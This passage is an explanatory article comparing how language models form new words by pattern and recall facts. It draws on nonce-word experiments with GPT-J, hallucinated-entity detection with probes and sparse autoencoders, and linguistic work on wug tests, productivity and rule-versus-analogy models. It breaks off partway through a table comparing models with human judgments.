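# Productive Generalization and Factual Recall in Language Models

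## What is the difference between forming something new and recalling a fact?

A language model continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece, choosing one, and repeating with the longer text. Engineers train the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. Training gives the model two abilities. *Productive generalization* is applying a learned pattern to form something the model never encountered, such as the plural of a new noun. *Factual recall* is retrieving an association stored in the weights during training, such as the link between a country and its capital. Both produce fluent text, but when the model generalizes where only recall could give a true answer, the result can be a plausible person, book or place that does not exist. Researchers usually call this "hallucination", a word that also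 covers many other errors.

### Two completions

The adjective "friquish" is a nonce word, meaning a word invented for an experiment. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, generated 50 such adjectives ending in -ish. They checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns that could be formed from them occur in the Pile, the public text collection used to train the 2021 open model GPT-J. Then they compared the probabilities that GPT-J gave to nouns like "friquishness" and "friquishity". English speakers easily form "friquishness" by analogy with "selfishness". Across all 50 adjectives and 12 wordings of the prompt, GPT-J gave the -ity form the higher probability only twice, for "turgeishity" and "prienishity". It could have learned this pattern from the Pile, which contains 1,502 nouns in -ishness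 and none in -ishity. Following the pattern is enough to make "friquishness" correct, with no fact about the world to check.

Many towns could complete the sentence "Her birthplace is the town of" when it is about a stranger. Her surname may suggest a country, but no pattern determines which of its towns is the true answer. The answer depends on where she was born, and someone with no record of her birth can only guess.

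Language models sometimes guess when they don't know a fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025 it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. They contrast spelling, where examples reveal a pattern, with birthdays, which they call "arbitrary facts". Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect dates that look just as plausible.

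Even the wrong answers got something right, though. Each was a real calendar date in the format that the prompt requested. Pattern took the model from all possible text down to about 365 candidates and could take it no further. Most factual answers probably mix the two abilities in this way, with recall needed only for the last step. (A lucky guess at that step looks exactly like recall, so measuring recall takes some care.)

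### Well formed or not, existing or not

Whether something is well formed and whether it exists are separate matters, which gives four combinations.

| | Exists | Does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed | "brick"; the footballer Robert Lewandowski | "friquishness"; the athlete "Roman Lewandowicz" |
| Not well formed | "Zbigniew", taken as an English name | "bnick"; "bzarshk" |

Lewandowicz is one of the invented athletes, all with names that follow Polish word structure, in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of the Polish Bielik models. Zbigniew is an example from Bailey and Hahn's *Determinants of Wordlikeness* (1998). English speakers can tell that it isn't an English name and couldn't be one, but many Poles have that name. Whether a word is well formed therefore depends on the language.

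How acceptable a word sounds is a matter of degree. Albright (2007), in *Gradient phonological acceptability as a grammatical effect*, ranks made-up words from "stin", which most speakers would accept as English, through "bwip" down to "bzarshk". Real words vary too. Bailey and Hahn point out that "rat" sounds more typical than "sphere" or "phlegm". Linguists use the term *potential word* for any word that a language's patterns allow, whether or not anyone uses it, and they have several measures of how freely a pattern yields new words.

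The form of a word doesn't show whether the word exists, so one has to look it up. The standard classroom example of a possible but nonexistent English word is "blick". A linguistics teacher named Eric wrote on his blog that he had never looked it up, and that when he did, he found it in both Dictionary.com and the Oxford English Dictionary. A commenter described a spreadsheet in which he and Albright had joined English syllable beginnings to syllable endings, ordered from most to least common. Almost all the combinations of the most common pieces were existing words. One of the most normal-sounding of the remaining combinations was "Kie", and someone replied that he knew two people with that name.

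Of the four combinations, only a well-formed but nonexistent name causes real trouble, because nothing about a name like "Roman Lewandowicz" prompts a reader to check it. "Bzarshk" is obviously made up. A reader may needlessly doubt an odd but real name like "Zbigniew", but can check and find that it exists.

Even in this cell, nonexistence is harmful only when a text claims that the thing exists. Sherlock Holmes does not exist, but stories about him mislead nobody. Novelists and companies naming new products regularly work in this cell. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) distinguishes fictional entities such as Holmes from both real ones and made-up ones like "Rhaela Durcett", for which a web search found no match.

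In 1931 the chemistry editor of *Webster's New International Dictionary* sent in a slip reading "D or d, cont./density", meaning that the letter can abbreviate "density". Somebody ran the letters together, and the 1934 edition listed "dord" as a noun meaning density. The word looks like "lord" and "ford", and the proofreaders let it through. Five years later an editor noticed that it had no etymology. "Dord" would have been a coinage in a poem, but it was an error in the dictionary because an entry is a claim that people use the word.

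The same classification applies to connections between things. DeepSeek-V3 linked Kalai to 3 July. Both exist, but the link between them does not, so the model produced a well-formed, nonexistent fact without inventing any entity.

*Obscure real entities* are existing people, places or things about which a model has learned little. A model that has no facts about either a lower-league Polish footballer or the fabricated Roman Lewandowicz may treat the two names much alike. The Bielik study therefore uses three groups of names (famous, obscure but real, and fabricated), since comparing only famous and fabricated names would not separate the effect of existence from that of familiarity. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) cautions that a model can register that an entity exists and still have no usable facts about it.

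### Names a user supplies and names a model produces

Suppose a user asks when the "Battle for Wagner" took place, though no such battle occurred. The name is one of more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and entities in *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), which were made by recombining pieces of real ones and discarding every result that appeared in a very large text corpus. The question supplies the fabricated name, and the model has to recognize that it has no information about it. Six open models from 2024 and 2025, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing exists and 33.4% of the time when asked what it means. Asking what something means presupposes that it exists, and the models often answered as if it did.

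Now suppose the user asks for court cases on some point of law, and the model itself comes up with the name of a case that no court ever heard. To study this kind of error, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had models write long answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each name, date and citation as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. Entities also counted as hallucinated when the search found too little information to decide, so some obscure real ones may have been mislabeled.

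Experiments on names supplied in the prompt do not establish what happens when a model produces a name itself, or the reverse. A supplied name is complete before the model writes anything, so the model can recognise it or fail to. A produced name is written piece by piece. When the model has written only "Jonathan", which fits many real people, there is no full name to recognise, and by the time the name is complete, the model has already asserted it. The invented names also differ, because researchers choose names that are absent from a corpus or a web search, whereas a model invents names from sequences to which it assigned a high probability. Even with supplied names, results depend on where researchers measure. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* found that real and fabricated names were easier to tell apart from a model's internal state at the end of the prompt than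 from its states while it answered.

### How a transformer processes a name

Saying anything about internal states takes a little machinery. Models read and write *subword tokens*, pieces of text that they treat as one unit. A common word is often a single piece, and a rare name usually takes several. To score "friquishness", Hofmann and colleagues added up the log probabilities of its pieces, each given the text before it:

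$$\log P(\text{word}) = \sum_i \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each subword token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of *layers* (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the vector. The running total is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, since every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, while the stream itself does no processing. The numbers that a model computes for a particular text are its *activations*, which change with every text while the weights stay fixed.

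A layer has two kinds of component. *Attention heads* move information between positions, so that a head at the end of a question can bring in something from the position of the name. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there; *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) credits MLPs with most of the work of extracting features from text. If $h$ is the vector at one position, a layer does this:

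$$\tilde{h} = h + \text{attention}, \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \tilde{h} + \text{MLP}(\tilde{h})$$

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next subword token. For some stored facts, researchers have traced a path through the model's components in which attention heads move an attribute from the name's position to the position where the answer starts.

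### How researchers read activations, and change them

A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. The recipe is to collect vectors from texts with known labels, say "supported" and "hallucinated", and fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out high for one label and low for the other. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Obeso and colleagues compute such a score at every subword token, from a layer near the top of the stack.

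The usual grade for a detector is *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. In the Bielik study, the tokenizer of the two smaller models (1.5 and 4.5 billion parameters) splits famous athletes' names into 3.19 subword tokens on average and fabricated ones into 3.90. Counting tokens therefore separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.681, without using any activations. A probe for fabricated names has to beat that baseline to show anything interesting. The linear probe of Obeso and colleagues reached 0.87 on Llama 3.3 70B (2024), against 0.71 for semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary.

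A good probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measures the difference between fake and real entities in six ways, including the length of the name's input vector before any layer has run. It treats all six as leaving open whether the signal drives behaviour.

Probes also need labels, so the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* does without them. It is a separate small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_j$ from a large dictionary:

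$$x \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j + b$$

For any given text, most of the amounts $a_j$ are zero. Each learned direction is called a *latent*, and the texts that activate it often suggest a meaning. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one latent in Gemma 2 2B (2024) that is active on familiar names such as "Michael Jordan" and another that is active on unfamiliar ones such as "Michael Joordan". Such a pattern is called a *familiarity signal*. The meaning is the researcher's interpretation of the examples. The dictionary's features can also vary with the random seed, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list among the method's known problems in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

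To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers use *steering*. They add the direction to the activations, $x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$, and see how the output changes. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that the addition carries forward to every later layer because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it. Ferrando and colleagues asked a Gemma 2 chat model about Wilson Brown, a basketball player they had made up. Without steering, the model declined to answer for lack of information, which they call *knowledge refusal*. When they added the direction for familiar names, it invented an answer. This is causal evidence, which probes don't provide. But their additions were about twice the size of the residual stream itself, and a change that large may produce behaviour that never occurs without steering.

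All these methods need access to activations, so most published results come from open models of roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters. Whether these results hold for the much larger commercial models is mostly unknown.

### The question

A language model produces all its text with the same stack of layers, choosing each subword token from the probable next ones. Forming a new word like "friquishness" and recalling a birthplace could be the same computation with different inputs. Or recall could depend on components that pattern-following doesn't use, in which case a researcher could damage one ability and leave the other intact. The central questions are whether there are two separable processes and whether anything inside the model shows which one produced an answer.

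A model might use separate processes to form something new and to recall a fact, yet leave no trace of the difference that a probe could read. A model with only one process might still have a familiarity signal, as a by-product of how often each name occurred in training. A useful signal would have to flag an invented birthplace for Roman Lewandowicz but not the noun "friquishness". Detecting novelty would not be enough, because both are new and well formed.

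## What makes a new word possible and a nonword plausible?

Linguists studied words like "friquishness" long before language models produced them. In *Word formation in generative grammar*, Aronoff (1976) distinguished the actual words of a language from its potential words, and held that a theory of word formation has to account for the potential ones, which means predicting what words people could use beyond those recorded in a dictionary.

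In the textbook chapter *Productivity and the Mental Lexicon*, Ingo Plag gives "cannibalizable" as an example of a potential word. He didn't find it in any source he consulted, including the Oxford English Dictionary. But English speakers seem able to add -able to any transitive verb, so anyone could use the word and expect others to understand it. Plag counts a word as actual if somebody has used it and other speakers can understand it. Many actual words break the rules. "Knowledgeable", for example, does not mean "able to be knowledged", so speakers have to remember its meaning. A potential word can't be irregular in this way because it has no history of use, so its meaning can only come from its parts. Speakers therefore need only productive generalization to understand "cannibalizable".

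The boundary is blurry because no two speakers know exactly the same words. Booij (1987) argues that the distinction is still relevant even though the boundary is unclear. He also cites Van Marle and Koefoed's observation that making up a new word feels like adding to the language, whereas making up a new sentence does not.

### The wug test

A child who says "witches" may have memorized the plural, so Berko, in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), asked children about words she had made up. Each child looked at 27 picture cards while an experimenter read out a text with a gap for the child to fill. One card showed a birdlike animal called "a wug" and then a second one, and the child had to complete "There are two ...". Berko tested 61 first graders and a smaller group of preschoolers, with ages ranging from four to seven. Twelve adults, all college graduates, set the standard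 for a correct answer.

The plural "wugs" was given correctly by 91% of the children, the same share that gave the real plural "glasses". But only 36% could form "tasses" from "tass", a word built to resemble "glass", and only 28% could form "nizzes". Most of the others repeated the word unchanged. The results for verbs were similar. While 73% of the children said "melted", only 33% said "motted" when they heard about a man who knows how to "mot". These children had stored words whose pattern they could not yet extend, so in people the ability to recall words is partly separate from the ability to generalize from them.

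Adults extended some irregular patterns too. 75% gave "glang" or "glung" as the past tense of "gling", and half gave "bang" or "bung" for "bing". Only one of 86 children said "bang". Yet no adult left "mot" unchanged in the past tense, although Berko counted about 19 English verbs that stay the same ("cut", "bet") and only about ten like "ring" and "cling". She attributed this to consistency, since nearly every verb in -ing changes its vowel, whereas many verbs in -t are regular ("pat", "pit"). People can therefore extend a small group's pattern to new words if the words in the group are alike and all follow that pattern.

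### When an existing word gets in the way

English has "curiosity" from "curious" and "monstrosity" from "monstrous", but speakers reject "gloriosity" and "furiosity". Aronoff attributes this to *blocking*, in which an existing word prevents speakers from using a regular rival with the same meaning. English already has "glory" and "fury", but it has no such noun for "curious". "Gloriousness" is still acceptable because, on Aronoff's account, words compete only for a place among stored words, and -ness is so regular that speakers need not store the words it forms. Embick and Marantz (2008) describe this reliance on stored words as the basis of his treatment. They also discuss a complication that Poser raised in 1992. A word sometimes seems to block a whole phrase, as "smarter" blocks "more smart", but Aronoff's list of stored words does not include phrases.

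If blocking depends on memory, it should fail when the memory is missing, and it does. None of Berko's preschoolers produced "rang", and children said "ringed" instead. When the experimenter corrected one child ("You mean it rang"), the child said that was what he had said, and then repeated "ringed". Children who couldn't recall the irregular form used the regular pattern. "Ringed" is a well-formed potential word, and the only problem with it is that English already has "rang".

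Names lack even this protection, because two people can easily have similar names. An athlete called Roman Lewandowicz is no less plausible because there is a footballer called Robert Lewandowski.

### Measuring productivity

Linguists call an affix *productive* if speakers use it to form new words, and they treat productivity as a matter of degree. *Type frequency*, the number of different words that contain the affix, is the obvious measure but can mislead, as Plag points out with -ment. English has hundreds of nouns in -ment, but speakers coined them centuries ago and rarely form new ones now.

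Baayen, in *Corpus linguistics in morphology*, describes a measure that gives more weight to rare words:

$$P = \frac{n_1}{N}$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of words with the affix that occur exactly once in a corpus, and $N$ is the *token frequency*, the total number of times words with the affix occur. Linguists call a word that occurs only once a *hapax legomenon*, or hapax. $P$ estimates the chance that the next word with the affix will be new to the corpus.

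English has two suffixes spelled -ful, which makes for a neat comparison. One forms nouns of measure, like "spoonful", and the other forms adjectives, like "careful". Plag gives these counts from the written part of the British National Corpus, about 90 million words:

| Suffix | Different words | Occurrences ($N$) | Hapaxes ($n_1$) | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -ful, as in "spoonful" | 136 | 2,615 | 60 | 0.023 |
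| -ful, as in "careful" | 154 | 77,316 | 22 | 0.00028 |

The measure suffix "-ful" is about 80 times as productive as the adjective suffix "-ful" when judged by the share of occurrences that are hapaxes (words that appear only once), though the two look about equally productive by type frequency. The measure suffix has 60 hapaxes in 2,615 occurrences, or roughly one in 44, including "bootful" (of river water) and "stickful" (of grease). The adjective suffix has 22 in 77,316, or about one in 3,500. Six adjectives, among them "successful" and "useful", make up more than half of its occurrences.

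Plag argues that rare words matter so much because people tend to store a frequent word like "acceptable" whole, even though it is regular, but have to take apart a rare one like "actualizable". Each time they do so, they strengthen the affix as a separate piece that they can use again. A hapax isn't necessarily a new word, but when Plag looked up the alphabetically first 20 hapaxes in -able, 13 were missing from *Webster's Third*.

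$P$ also matches people's behaviour in a case where simpler counts do not. Dutch has a suffix -ster for female agents and a verb prefix ver-. In a corpus of 42 million words, ver- appeared in more distinct words (985 against 370) and more hapaxes (274 against 161), but its $P$ was only 0.001, against 0.031 for -ster. When Baayen gave people five minutes to list words with a given affix, they invented many more with -ster than with ver-. $P$ falls as a corpus grows, so comparisons across corpora need care. The Good-Turing estimate, a general method for estimating the probability of unseen events, uses the same count of things seen once.

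Later work has confirmed that rare words are informative but cast some doubt on the explanation that they are new coinages. Pierrehumbert and Granell (2018), in *On hapax legomena and morphological productivity*, examined 133 word beginnings and endings in a Wikipedia download of 1.24 billion words. Hapaxes from a sample of only about 3 million words predicted well which of these pieces would be common among the very rare words of the whole collection. Words that occurred more than 600 times predicted this poorly. But many of the hapaxes can't have been new coinages. Some were technical terms such as "interaural", and others were place names. The ending -ville had 17 times the productivity of -shire, but few if any editors would have made up a town, because Wikipedia requires outside sources for its articles. A high count of rare place names can therefore reflect how many obscure places there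 are and be poor evidence of how often people invent names.

### Why "blick" sounds better than "bnick"

All these words contain familiar parts. "Blick" contains none, and it still sounds like English, whereas "bnick" does not. The most direct explanation is *phonotactics*, the patterns of which sounds can follow which in a language. Many English words begin with "bl" and none begin with "bn". One can put a number on this by multiplying the probabilities of each sound given the one before it:

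$$P(\text{blick}) = P(b \mid \text{start}) \times P(l \mid b) \times P(i \mid l) \times P(k \mid i) \times P(\text{end} \mid k)$$

This is the same calculation that gave GPT-J's score for "friquishness", except that it uses sounds instead of subword tokens and each sound's probability depends only on the sound before it. For "bnick", the second factor is practically zero. Position also matters, since "b" can come before "n" in the middle of a word, as in "abnormal".

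Phonotactics also helped the children in Berko's study. English words can't end in "g" plus a voiceless "s", so a child who knows to add some kind of "s" to "wug" will automatically get the right one. After the vowel of "kra", both "s" and "z" are possible, so the children had to know the plural rule itself. They gave the correct plural 79% of the time for "kra", compared with 91% for "wug".

"Blick" also resembles many existing words: "black", "block", "brick", "click", "flick" and "slick" are each one sound away. Perhaps people judge it only by these *neighbours*, not by sequence probabilities. The two explanations are hard to separate, because common sequences are those that occur in many words. But the explanations make different predictions for some nonwords. "Bnick" is one sound away from "brick" and "nick", despite its impossible beginning, while "tegornable", one of the adjectives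 that Hofmann and colleagues generated, consists of ordinary sequences and has no close neighbour.

Bailey and Hahn had people rate how typical nonwords sounded, then tested how well sequence probability and similarity to existing words predicted the ratings. Each explained some of the variation in ratings that the other could not. Albright disagrees about their relative importance. In his 2007 paper on gradient acceptability, he argues that most of the gradation comes from knowledge of sound patterns and little from comparison with particular words. On either account, a person can find a nonword plausible without having any information about it.

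A long word sounds even better when its parts are recognizable. "Precancellation" is very rare, but it seems familiar because "pre-", "cancel" and "-ation" are. Hofmann and colleagues tested this on 2,835 rare words from the Hoosier Lexicon, a collection of English words that people had rated for familiarity on a seven-point scale. The 1,005 words that split into a simpler word and affixes had higher average ratings than the 1,830 that did not. So the feeling that a word is familiar is weak evidence of having encountered it before.

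Experimenters who need many nonwords use software based on these ideas. Wuggy, which Keuleers and Brysbaert published in 2010, starts from a real word. It splits each syllable into opening consonants, vowel and closing consonants, then replaces some of these pieces with others that real words have in the same place. It could turn "brick" into "blick" by replacing "br" with "bl". It also compares how common the transitions between pieces are, so experimenters can choose nonwords that match the original.

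UniPseudo, which Hofmann and colleagues used for their adjectives, needs only a list of words. It counts how often each letter follows each short sequence of letters in the list, then builds a nonword one letter at a time, choosing each letter at random according to those counts. Given a list of adjectives in -ish, a simple version that looks back one letter could make "friquish" by taking the step from "f" to "r" from "freakish", the step from "r" to "i" from "priggish", and the rest from "cliquish". Every pair of adjacent letters in the resulting nonword occurs in a real word. The program can also produce a real word by chance, so its output needs checking.

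### Rules or analogy

People might work out the form of a new word by extracting rules from the words they know, or by comparing the new word with stored examples. Both ideas have been implemented as computer models, and seven verbs are enough to show how they differ: cling–clung, fling–flung, sting–stung, zing–zinged, plan–planned, hug–hugged and rub–rubbed. The task is to find the past tense of Berko's made-up verb "gling".

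*Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization* (Albright and Hayes, 2002) describes the *Minimal Generalization Learner*, which starts with one rule per verb, such as "change i to u between cl and ng". It then compares rules that make the same change and keeps only what their contexts share. The real model represents sounds with many features, but this small version represents consonants only by their place in the mouth and whether they are voiced.

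"Cling" and "sting" share the final "ng", and their "l" and "t" both have the tongue at the ridge behind the upper teeth. That gives the rule "change i to u before final ng, after a consonant made at the ridge". Four of the seven verbs meet this description, which is the rule's *scope*. It gives the right answer for three of them, its *hits*, and the wrong one for "zing". On the regular side, "plan" and "hug" both end in a voiced consonant, so the rule is "add d after a voiced consonant". Its scope is all seven verbs and it has four hits. (The learner also finds narrower rules. The one from "cling" and "fling" requires a voiceless consonant before the "l", so it does not fit "gling".)

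Dividing hits by scope gives each rule's reliability. Since three out of four is less convincing than 750 out of 1,000, the model lowers the score of rules with little support:

$$p^* = \frac{\text{hits} + 0.5}{\text{scope} + 1}, \qquad \text{confidence} = p^* - z\sqrt{\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{\text{scope}}}$$

The number $z$ sets the size of the correction. With $z = 1$, the vowel rule gets a confidence of $0.70 - 0.23 = 0.47$ and the regular rule gets $0.56 - 0.19 = 0.37$. The model uses these values to estimate how good each form sounds, so it rates "glung" above "glinged".

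The *Generalized Context Model*, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed for categorization in general, stores verbs instead of forming rules. It measures how similar a new verb is to each stored verb, then adds up the similarities for each kind of past tense. Suppose similarity starts at 1 and halves with every sound one has to change, add or remove to turn one verb into the other. The table shows the sums for "gling" and a second made-up verb, "ning".

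| Stored verb | Similarity to "gling" | Similarity to "ning" |
|---|---|---|
| cling | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| fling | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| sting | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Total for vowel change** | **1.25** | **0.75** |
| zing | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| plan | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| hug | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| rub | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| **Total for adding -d** | **0.5** | **0.8125** |

The models agree on "gling" but not on "ning". The rule learner predicts the vowel change for both, because "n" is another consonant made at the ridge behind the upper teeth and the same two rules apply with the same confidence. The analogical model predicts "ninged", mainly because "ning" is so similar to "zing".

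Albright and Hayes (2003), in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, consider this kind of behaviour a defect. They ran a wug test on adults and compared the ratings with the predictions of rule-based and analogical models. The analogical model favoured implausible forms based on a single very similar verb, and it missed patterns that depend on abstract properties of sounds. People can apply a pattern without a close example. English speakers who pronounce "Bach" with the German final consonant agree on how to say the past tense of "to out-Bach", though no ordinary English verb ends in that sound.

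Analogy did better in a study of how people's past-tense choices change. In Rácz, Beckner and colleagues' *Morphological convergence as on-line lexical analogy* (2020), people chose past tenses for nonce verbs, played a word-matching game with an automated partner, and then chose again. Those whose partner favoured regular forms moved towards regular forms, and the shift also depended on which verbs the partner had made regular. Both models helped to explain the choices before the game, but only the analogical model captured the shift afterwards. This fits the idea that people store each new form and generalize from it straight away. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that people use only one method.

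### One mechanism or two?

Steven Pinker and colleagues proposed the *dual-mechanism* theory, in which a single rule adds -ed to any verb, while an associative memory stores irregular forms and can extend them by analogy to similar verbs ("splung" from "spling"). If memory supplies a past tense, it blocks the rule. McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, say this theory predicts that children acquire the regular ending suddenly, that the ending applies uniformly whatever a verb sounds like or means, and that damage can affect the rule system separately. Their own *connectionist* account, in which one network of weighted connections handles all verbs, makes the opposite predictions.

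The evidence on uniformity favours the critics. Albright and Hayes found that people's ratings of regular past tenses also depended on the sound of the verb. For example, English verbs that end in a voiceless "f", "th", "s" or "sh" are always regular, and speakers are sensitive to this without being aware of it. A single rule that ignores how a verb sounds could not produce that result, but several rules with different levels of confidence could, and so could analogy. The finding therefore counts against Pinker's particular rule but leaves open whether people have rules at all. The prediction about damage is closest to the question about language models.

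Whichever mechanism people use, they seem to learn patterns from the number of different words, and much less from how often each word occurs (its token frequency). The English past tense is strong evidence for this. Baayen cites counts for 1,600 simple verbs, 146 irregular and 1,454 regular. The irregular verbs are so common ("go", "say", "take") that they account for about 2.5 times as many occurrences as all the regular ones together. Yet speakers form new past tenses by adding -ed, whereas they would mostly change a vowel if token frequency determined productivity.

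Both cognitive models can likewise count each word once or count every occurrence. For the made-up adjective "pepulative", the Generalized Context Model predicts "pepulativity" if it counts words and "pepulativeness" if it counts occurrences. Hofmann and colleagues found that the Pile contains 88 nouns formed from -lative adjectives with -ity and only 27 with -ness. But "manipulativeness", a close neighbour of "pepulativeness", occurs 1,544 times, against 26 for "manipulativity".

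As part of their work on GPT-J, Hofmann and colleagues tested which version is more like people by asking 22 English speakers to choose between the two nouns for each made-up adjective. On the 50 adjectives in -ive, the analogical model matched the majority choice 76% of the time when it counted words and 70% when it counted occurrences. On the 50 in -ous, the figures were 64% and 52%. The rule learner also did better in both groups when it counted words. The differences are small (6 percentage points is three adjectives), and 64% is not far above guessing. But all four comparisons favor counting words, which agrees with earlier experiments on how people extend patterns.

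## Do language models form new words by rule or by analogy?

People seem to extend a pattern according to how many different words show it. A language model might do the same, or it might follow the pattern it has read most often, and in either case it could work by rule or by analogy. A model that produces "friquishness" could be doing any of these. A rule that adds -ness after -ish would produce the word, and so would analogy, because every similar adjective takes -ness. Hofmann and colleagues point out that most earlier studies of language models had the same problem because they looked at very regular patterns, such as subject-verb agreement, where rules and analogy give the same answers.

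### Four predictions for 200 made-up adjectives

To distinguish rules from analogy, Hofmann and colleagues added suffixes with mixed behaviour. Besides the 50 adjectives in -ish, they made up 50 each in -able, -ive and -ous, such as "tegornable", "cormasive" and "momogorous", and again checked whether GPT-J preferred the -ity noun or the -ness noun. The 12 prompts ranged from just the adjective and an arrow to an instruction to turn the adjective into a noun.

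They also fitted the rule learner and the analogical model to the adjective–noun pairs of these four kinds in the Pile, in one version counting each distinct word once and in the other counting every occurrence. The scores below are the share of adjectives for which each cognitive model chose the same noun as GPT-J, averaged over the prompts.

| Suffix | Nouns in the Pile (-ity / -ness) | Rules, counting words | Rules, counting occurrences | Analogy, counting words | Analogy, counting occurrences |
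|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 11,081 / 1,034 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| -ish | 0 / 1,502 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| -ive | 4,508 / 2,438 | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.622 | **0.688** |
| -ous | 1,372 / 2,450 | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.610 | **0.703** |

Adjectives with regular suffixes can't distinguish the four cognitive models, which all choose -ity after -able and -ness after -ish every time. The rule learner and the analogical model agree on only 54% of adjectives ending in -ive and -ous. For these two endings, the analogical model that counts occurrences matches GPT-J most closely.

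"Pepulative" shows how this happens. The rule learner's highest-confidence rule for the word adds -ity after -tive, so both of its versions predict "pepulativity". The analogical model also predicts "pepulativity" when it counts each word once, but it predicts "pepulativeness" when it counts every occurrence, because "manipulativeness" is so common. GPT-J preferred "pepulativeness" too.

The margins are small, though. For -ive, the gap between 0.688 and 0.662 amounts to about one adjective in 50 and is not statistically significant. Analogy as such did not win either, because the analogical model that counts words has the lowest score for both suffixes, below both rule learners. Only analogy combined with counting occurrences fits best, and it still disagrees with GPT-J about three times in ten. (Some of that disagreement is unavoidable. GPT-J's choice can change with the prompt, while a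 cognitive model gives one answer per adjective.)

### Does it matter how often the model has read a word?

GPT-J might still use rules for the regular suffixes and analogy for the others, as the dual-mechanism theory proposes for people. Under the linguist Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle, a rule covering $N$ words is productive only if it has no more than $N / \ln N$ exceptions. In the table, 1,034 of the 12,115 nouns formed from -able adjectives are exceptions to -ity, which is within the limit of about 1,290. The nouns formed from -ive adjectives include 2,438 exceptions, which is over their limit of about 785. A learner that obeyed the principle would have a rule for -able but not for -ive.

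*Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which infants' behaviour fits such a threshold. Fourteen-month-olds who heard 16 sentences learned a rule when 11 followed it and 5 did not, but failed to learn it when the split was 10 to 6. The formula's limit for 16 sentences is 5.8 exceptions.

Hofmann and colleagues looked for rules in GPT-J with a test on real words. They took adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that noun:

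$$\text{confidence} = \log P(\text{attested noun}) - \log P(\text{unattested noun})$$

Then they compared nouns that occur at most 10 times in the Pile with nouns that occur more than 100 times. A purely rule-based theory predicts no difference between these groups. On that theory, a learner remembers an adjective like "selfish" and the rule that adds -ness, but it doesn't store "selfishness" and instead builds the word each time. How often it has seen "selfishness" should therefore not affect how confidently it chooses that noun.

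GPT-J was more confident about the frequent nouns for all ten adjective suffixes tested and with every prompt. The effect of frequency was smallest for the most regular suffixes and grew with the competition between -ity and -ness. A measure of that competition accounted for 75% of the variation in the size of the effect. Analogy explains this well. If all the similar words take -ness, remembering the particular noun adds little, but if they are divided between -ness and -ity, remembering it can determine which suffix the model chooses.

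GPT-J had clearly learned a lot about individual words. Across 48,995 adjectives from the Pile, its preferred noun form matched the more common one in the Pile an average of 89.5% of the time. The match rate ranged from 78.8% for adjectives ending in -ous to 99.9% for those ending in -less.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J handles none of these suffixes by rule. The frequency test refutes a theory in which regular words aren't stored in memory. But a system could remember the words it has read and still use a rule for words it hasn't. People may do both, since they seem to store frequent regular words such as "acceptable" whole. Training also raises the probability of the text a language model reads, so frequency should have some effect however the model forms new words.

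The two odd nouns that GPT-J preferred, "turgeishity" and "prienishity", are perhaps better evidence against a strict rule. Both came from a single prompt, and neither cognitive model ever produces such a form. Hofmann and colleagues argue in their preprint that GPT-J preferred them because a transformer can't completely ignore any part of its input, so the letters before -ish affect the result even though they are irrelevant to the choice of noun.

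### Are the models' choices like people's?

Twenty-two English speakers judged the same adjectives. Each saw half of them, so each adjective received 11 judgments. Hofmann and colleagues used the majority choice as the standard and added GPT-4, from 2023, to the comparison.

| Share of choices matching the majority | -able | -ish | -ive | -ous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy, counting words | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.760 | 0.640 |
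| GPT-J | 0.893 | 0.997 | 0.632 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.440 | 0.400 |

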